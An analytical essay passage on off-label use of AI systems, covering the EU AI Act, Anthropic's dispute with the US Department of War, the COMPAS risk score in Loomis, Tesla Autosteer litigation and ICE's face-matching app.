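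*Building Trust* (2024) proposes that model cards should also list the problems a developer has no intention or ability to fix. Its example is a language model with no protection against prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a model's input to hijack it. This information would be useful to buyers, but developers might start labeling known weaknesses "out of scope" to avoid fixing them.

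The most informative response is to test for foreseeable uses, intended or not. If many people ask a chatbot about medicines, its developer can measure how often the answers are wrong. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments require developers of the most capable models to report their evaluation results, describe what the models do, summarise how they monitor them after release, and review their entries twice a year. The registry would set no mandatory standards, so a developer could still leave out an awkward test, perhaps because publishing results on medical questions could look like an admission that medical advice is an intended use.

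### Purpose under the EU AI Act

Article 3 of the EU's AI Act, as published in July 2024, defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider (roughly, its developer) intends, including the context and conditions of use. The instructions, sales material and technical documentation count as evidence of that purpose, so a developer that advertises a product for screening job applicants cannot easily exclude that use in the small print. The Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. The provider of a high-risk system must assess the risks of both the intended use and such misuse, so it cannot ignore a likely use by leaving it out of the instructions.

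Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a deployer that changes a system's purpose to a high-risk use, such as by setting up a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants, takes on the provider's duties. These include managing risks, writing technical documentation, completing a conformity assessment and monitoring the system in use. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, notes that deployers can also acquire these duties by putting their own brand on another company's system or substantially modifying it. Medicine has no close equivalent, since a doctor who prescribes off-label does not take on the duties of a drug company.

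This gives deployers a good reason to read the intended use before departing from it. But Article 25 also gives developers a reason to write restrictions. The original developer must normally give the new provider information and technical help, unless it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The deployer could then have to do all the work with much less information. It is also unclear whether a recruiter who merely pastes CVs into a public chatbot has changed its intended purpose, because the provider's documents define that purpose and they remain the same.

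The company ranking applicants does not yet have these duties. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), an amending regulation adopted in May 2026 postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses, including hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. By October 2026, only one of the harmonised standards had appeared.

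Other parts of the Act already apply. The definitions and the first bans on particular practices, such as social scoring, took effect in February 2025. The duties on providers of general-purpose models followed in August 2025, and Mills reports that the EU's AI Office gained enforcement powers over these models in August 2026. These providers must tell companies that build on a model which tasks it is intended for and what its acceptable use policy is, including the uses it prohibits.

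### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A usage policy depends on customers accepting it, and the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, decided not to accept Anthropic's. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave them looser terms than it gave commercial customers, allowing offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

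In February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. When the company refused, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth's department designated it a supply chain risk, which lets the department exclude a company from defence contracts.

Anthropic's case on autonomous warfare was mainly that Claude could not do the task reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. A developer that has tested a model is well placed to make this kind of statement about its knowledge limits. On surveillance, the company argued that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. The point about the law is a political judgement, much like OpenAI's refusal to approve surveillance with CLIP at any level of performance, and a developer has no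 special authority on such questions.

The government's main argument was that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", as Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote in a statement quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Thayer (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, adds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that the military faces operational uncertainty when the supplier of an essential system reserves control over lawful uses. Thayer also filed a brief supporting the government.

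This argument has force, because voters can remove a government whose military decisions they dislike but have no such power over Anthropic. The department was in effect claiming the freedom doctors have to go beyond the maker's label on their own judgement. The practical worry about control is weaker. The California court found that the policy on military work was "a purely contractual limit", which Anthropic could not enforce technologically, and that the company could not directly see how the department used Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

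The government also argued that it could not trust Anthropic to ensure the integrity of its models. At a hearing in May, two appeals judges seemed receptive, and one, Neomi Rao, called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But every large model is a black box in that sense, and the government conceded in the California case that Anthropic's was no riskier than the others.

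Courts have ruled differently under different laws. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process. The court accepted that the department may choose its own suppliers, but held that the measures against Anthropic went much further. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled 2–1 for the government in a challenge under a separate 2018 law on supply chain security. The majority considered weighing the risks of new technology to be the secretary's responsibility, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

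The dispute is over what the government may do to a developer that insists on restricting how customers use its models. Neither ruling forbids such restrictions. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the appeals ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending on 20 November, and the September ruling remained in force.

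## Three uses beyond stated limits: sentencing, driving and face recognition

Unlike the Pentagon, most deployers start using a system without negotiating over its developer's limits. A Wisconsin judge used a risk score in sentencing, which its developer had not designed it for, and a Florida driver used Tesla's steering software on a kind of road that the owner's manual excluded. US immigration agents now use face matching, familiar from airports, to identify people in the street, where both the setting and the decision are different.

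### A risk score at sentencing

COMPAS is a program that scores how likely an offender is to commit another crime. Northpointe developed it to help corrections departments decide where to place offenders, how to manage them and what treatment to plan. It uses the offender's criminal file and an interview, and gives scores from one to ten for pretrial risk, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. If a score is too high, a treatment planner may send someone to classes he doesn't need, but a judge who relies on it may send him to prison.

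Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a background report with Loomis's COMPAS scores, which were high on all three scales. The report warned against using the scores to decide how harsh a sentence should be or whether to send someone to prison. The prosecutor cited the scores anyway. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and imposed six years of confinement and five of supervision.

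Loomis argued that using the score had denied him due process. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected that argument in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). He had complained that he could not check the score because Northpointe kept the formula as a trade secret. The court replied that he could check the information behind it, such as his number of past arrests, and could dispute the result. This answered only part of his complaint, because he could correct a wrong number of arrests but could not show that the program gave arrests too much weight.

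He also argued that a score based on group data denied him an individualized sentence. The court agreed that COMPAS identifies high-risk groups rather than high-risk individuals. The corrections department says that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a record of failing supervision will score medium or high for violence even if they have never committed a violent offence. But the court held that a judge could weigh the score alongside other evidence. It also accepted the program's use of gender, on the ground that this made the predictions more accurate.

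The court's best argument for allowing the score was that judges have to predict who will reoffend anyway. Without a tool, they often rely on intuition, which nobody validates. A mediocre score could still improve on intuition, provided the judge knows how limited the score's accuracy is.

The evidence before the court was mixed. A 2007 review for California's prison department found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among the state's inmates. A 2010 study for the same department used a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The general scale scored 0.70, which met the conventional standard, but the violence scale fell short. The news organisation ProPublica had found that in one Florida county, COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk far more often than white defendants, though Northpointe disputed the analysis. Nobody had completed a validation study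 on Wisconsin's population.

The court therefore allowed judges to use the score, with restrictions. They may use it to divert low-risk offenders from prison, to assess whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision, and to set the conditions of that supervision. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor on community supervision. They must also give independent reasons for the sentence. These rules are hard to apply because, when a judge is choosing between prison and probation, deciding whether someone can safely stay in the community is nearly the same as deciding whether to imprison them.

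Background reports with COMPAS scores must now carry written cautions about the tool's secret formula, its reliance on group data, the lack of a Wisconsin validation study and concerns about how it classifies minority offenders. They must also state that COMPAS "was not developed for use at sentencing". Even a perfect forecast of reoffending would serve only some of the purposes of a sentence, because judges also punish past conduct and try to deter other people. The court called risk tools "a poor fit" for setting the length and severity of a sentence.

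The Wisconsin Supreme Court concluded that the score had made no difference to Loomis. The sentencing judge had said at a later hearing that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS, and the higher court found that the judge "essentially gave it little or no weight". The judge's statement is weak evidence because it came only after Loomis had challenged the sentence, the judge had named the score as a reason when imposing it, and people are poor at telling how much a number has influenced them. On the other hand, the judge had other substantial grounds, and Loomis's lawyer conceded that the defence would not have challenged the same sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS. A comparison of many similar offenders, some sentenced by judges who saw a score and some by judges who did not, would be stronger evidence than this single case.

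In separate opinions, Chief Justice Patience Roggensack stressed that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it, and Justice Shirley Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. The justices wrote these cautions without understanding the program well. Abrahamson disclosed that the court had asked both sides how COMPAS worked, had received few answers, and had then refused to accept a brief from Northpointe.

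Northpointe's successor, equivant, now publicises the use of COMPAS in sentencing, although the court cautioned that the product was not developed for that purpose. The company's *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* says that Wisconsin can continue to use COMPAS "to aid judges with sentencing decisions", and also quotes the court's condition that judges observe the limits.

### Autosteer on the wrong road

Tesla's Autopilot combines cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the car ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The driver has to supervise both. The manual for the 2019 Model S limited Autosteer to "highways and limited-access roads" and required the driver's full attention. But drivers could switch Autosteer on elsewhere, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025).

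The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers. After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, it recommended that six carmakers, including Tesla, build in safeguards to limit systems like Autopilot to the conditions they were designed for, and develop better ways to detect inattentive drivers. Tesla did not respond. The company maintains that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the vehicle safety regulator, later rejected the recommendations.

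On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, along Card Sound Road, a two-lane rural road with no central divider. He pressed the accelerator, raising the car's speed from 45 mph, Autopilot's limit on such roads, to 62 mph. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it did not brake or warn him about them. It ran through the junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died, and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured.

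McGee had also broken the manual's other condition, that drivers pay full attention. In three months of owning the car, he had already received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. After a strikeout, he often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and kept using Autopilot. A driver could therefore reset the car's check on attention in seconds, and the car had no check to keep Autosteer off roads it was not meant for.

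NHTSA's investigation concentrated on attention. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially alleged to have been in use. The agency sorted 467 of them into three patterns:

- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Thirteen of these crashes were fatal, with 14 deaths.
- In 145, the car lost its grip, for example on a wet road.
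- In 111, the driver appeared to have switched off Autosteer by accident while the cruise control stayed on.

For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. In 59 of them, it was at least five seconds, which is strong evidence that drivers were not watching the road. The figures do not show how often drivers were on roads the manual excluded, because the agency did not sort the crashes by road type. They also do not give a crash rate, because Tesla's data missed many crashes.

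NHTSA concluded that the gap between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do had led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes". The EU's AI Act uses much the same concept of foreseeable misuse. NHTSA closed its investigation after Tesla recalled all cars with Autopilot in December 2023 over insufficient controls. Even after the recall, Tesla did not restrict Autosteer to the roads named in the manual.

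Benavides Leon's family and Angulo sued Tesla, and McGee settled with them separately. In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. One of the plaintiffs' main arguments was that Tesla had failed to restrict Autopilot to suitable roads, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). They also argued that the car monitored drivers poorly and should have braked, so we can't tell from the verdict how much the lack of a road restriction influenced the jury. The victims were bystanders. Under most states' rules, a driver who bore the other 67% of the blame would have collected nothing from Tesla.

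Tesla (2025) asked the judge to overturn the verdict, arguing that McGee alone caused the crash. He was speeding, his foot was on the accelerator, and he admitted that he would have stopped if he had been watching. He knew the junction well and that stopping was his responsibility. The plaintiffs' own experts accepted that he might have crashed without Autopilot, as other drivers have at the same stop sign. But McGee also testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. That belief may have made him more willing to reach for the phone. If so, Autopilot contributed to the crash even though he was reckless, but there is no way to test this.

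Tesla also defended the lack of a road restriction. It said that more than 70 models had driver-assistance systems in 2019, and that only the Cadillac CT-6 limited its system to approved roads. Unlike Tesla's system, the Cadillac's let drivers take their hands off the wheel. Tesla added that industry guidance left the choice of road to the driver, and that a restriction would have denied careful drivers a useful safety feature. This is a good argument that having no road restriction was normal in 2019.

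It is less convincing as an explanation of why Tesla could not do more. Tesla said a map-based restriction would have been of little use for a system that followed lane markings through cameras. Yet the car already held Autopilot to a lower speed off the highway, and Tesla said in its filing that it "had flagged" Card Sound Road for reduced speed. If the software could identify the road well enough to slow down, it could probably have kept Autosteer off there. It is also odd that Tesla limited Autosteer to highways in the manual if it was suitable wherever the lane markings were clear.

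A road restriction might still not have prevented the crash, since McGee could have pressed the accelerator and looked for his phone in any car. One of the plaintiffs' experts thought the tighter controls introduced with the 2023 recall would "probably" have prevented it, because they would probably have suspended McGee from using Autopilot on any road that day.

The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Claims Journal, 2026), and Tesla appealed. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that the verdict will deter carmakers from adding safety features, since including one may oblige them to include others. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects to punishing Tesla when the jury put more of the blame on the driver.

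That objection proves little by itself, because a company can bear a third of the blame for a crash and still have behaved very badly. Tesla has a better argument against the punitive damages. Florida law reserves them for a reckless disregard for life comparable to manslaughter, and the company says a state appeals court rejected such damages in 2025 on a nearly identical record. Tesla's appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026).

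### Face matching in street stops

At an airport, face matching usually checks a traveller's claimed identity. A program compares the traveller's face with the passport photograph, or with photographs of the people booked on the flight. An officer in the street may have no name to check, and must then search a large database for one.

In spring 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) launched a phone app called Mobile Fortify. Two DHS agencies, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection (CBP), use it to photograph people's faces or fingerprints and look for a match in government records. beSpacific's *New ICE mobile app pushes biometric policing onto American streets* carries a report from Biometric Update that likens the app to surveillance "previously confined to airports and ports of entry".

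WIRED reviewed records on the app and reported in February 2026 that it "is not designed to reliably identify people in the streets". According to the extract in beSpacific's *ICE and CBP’s Face-Recognition App Can’t Actually Verify Who People Are*, the app was approved only after DHS abandoned its own privacy rules. By one estimate, ICE had by then used it more than 100,000 times, on citizens as well as immigrants. A summary of the findings on the campaign site Ban the Cams, *ICE and CBP's Face-Recognition App Can't Actually Verify Who People Are* (2026), adds that the app produces leads rather than positive identifications, and names NEC as its developer.

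Whether this counts as off-label use depends on whose statement of purpose one reads. DHS launched the app to "determine or verify" the identities of people whom its officers had stopped or detained, so a street scan is a use the department intended. But if a match is only a lead, an officer who treats it as proof of identity has gone beyond the technology's knowledge limits, whatever the department's stated purpose.

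ICE appears to treat matches from its facial recognition app as conclusive. *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App*, a 404 Media article, quotes a statement that ICE officials had described an apparent match as a "definitive" determination of a person's status. The officials reportedly added that when the app identifies someone as an alien, officers can disregard proof of US citizenship, even a birth certificate. A birth certificate is independent evidence that could expose a false match.

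404 Media's *ICE's Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* reports testimony that is hard to reconcile with that confidence. A CBP official described an immigration raid in which the app returned two different names for one detained woman, both of them wrong. One case doesn't establish how often the app fails, but it shows that a match can't be definitive.

The number of photographs searched is one reason to expect such errors. Suppose a program wrongly matches two different people once in every million comparisons. A search would then produce, on average, one false match for every million photographs searched.

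| Photographs searched | Expected false matches per search |
|---|---|
| 1 (a passport) | 0.000001 |
| 300 (a flight) | 0.0003 |
| 200 million | 200 |
| 1.2 billion | 1,200 |

The error rate per comparison is the same in every row. With 300 photographs, the program would produce about one false match for every 3,300 passengers. With 1.2 billion, it would produce 1,200 false matches for every person scanned, and the right person might not be among the candidates.

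The false-match rate of one in a million is an invented figure, not Mobile Fortify's, and the app may not search all 1.2 billion photographs. Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) gives that number for the databases behind the app, while Straight Arrow News' *Facial recognition app gives ICE access to 200 million images* gives 200 million. Many of the photographs may also show the same people. An operator can require a closer resemblance before the program reports a match, but the false-match rate would have to fall to one in four trillion to bring the expected number of false matches for 1.2 billion photographs back down to 0.0003. A stricter setting would also miss more true matches, especially in blurred or badly lit photographs taken on a pavement.

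DHS defends the app as a tool for establishing who someone is, and officers do need one. A person without papers may give a false name, and if officers took everyone to an office for fingerprinting, some people who could have left in minutes would be held for hours. A quick scan could also clear a citizen whom an officer wrongly suspects. The app can read fingerprints too, so officers can check a doubtful face match. These are good reasons to use a match as a lead, but they don't justify preferring it to a birth certificate.

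According to an internal DHS document obtained by 404 Media, ICE does not let people decline a scan, so they can't avoid the risk of a false match. The document also says that the department keeps the photographs, including those of US citizens, for 15 years.

In November 2025, 404 Media reported that CBP had launched a related app, Mobile Identify, for state and local officers who do immigration work. After a scan, the officer received an instruction either to contact ICE to detain the person or to let the person go, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. An officer who receives only that instruction cannot judge how good the match was.
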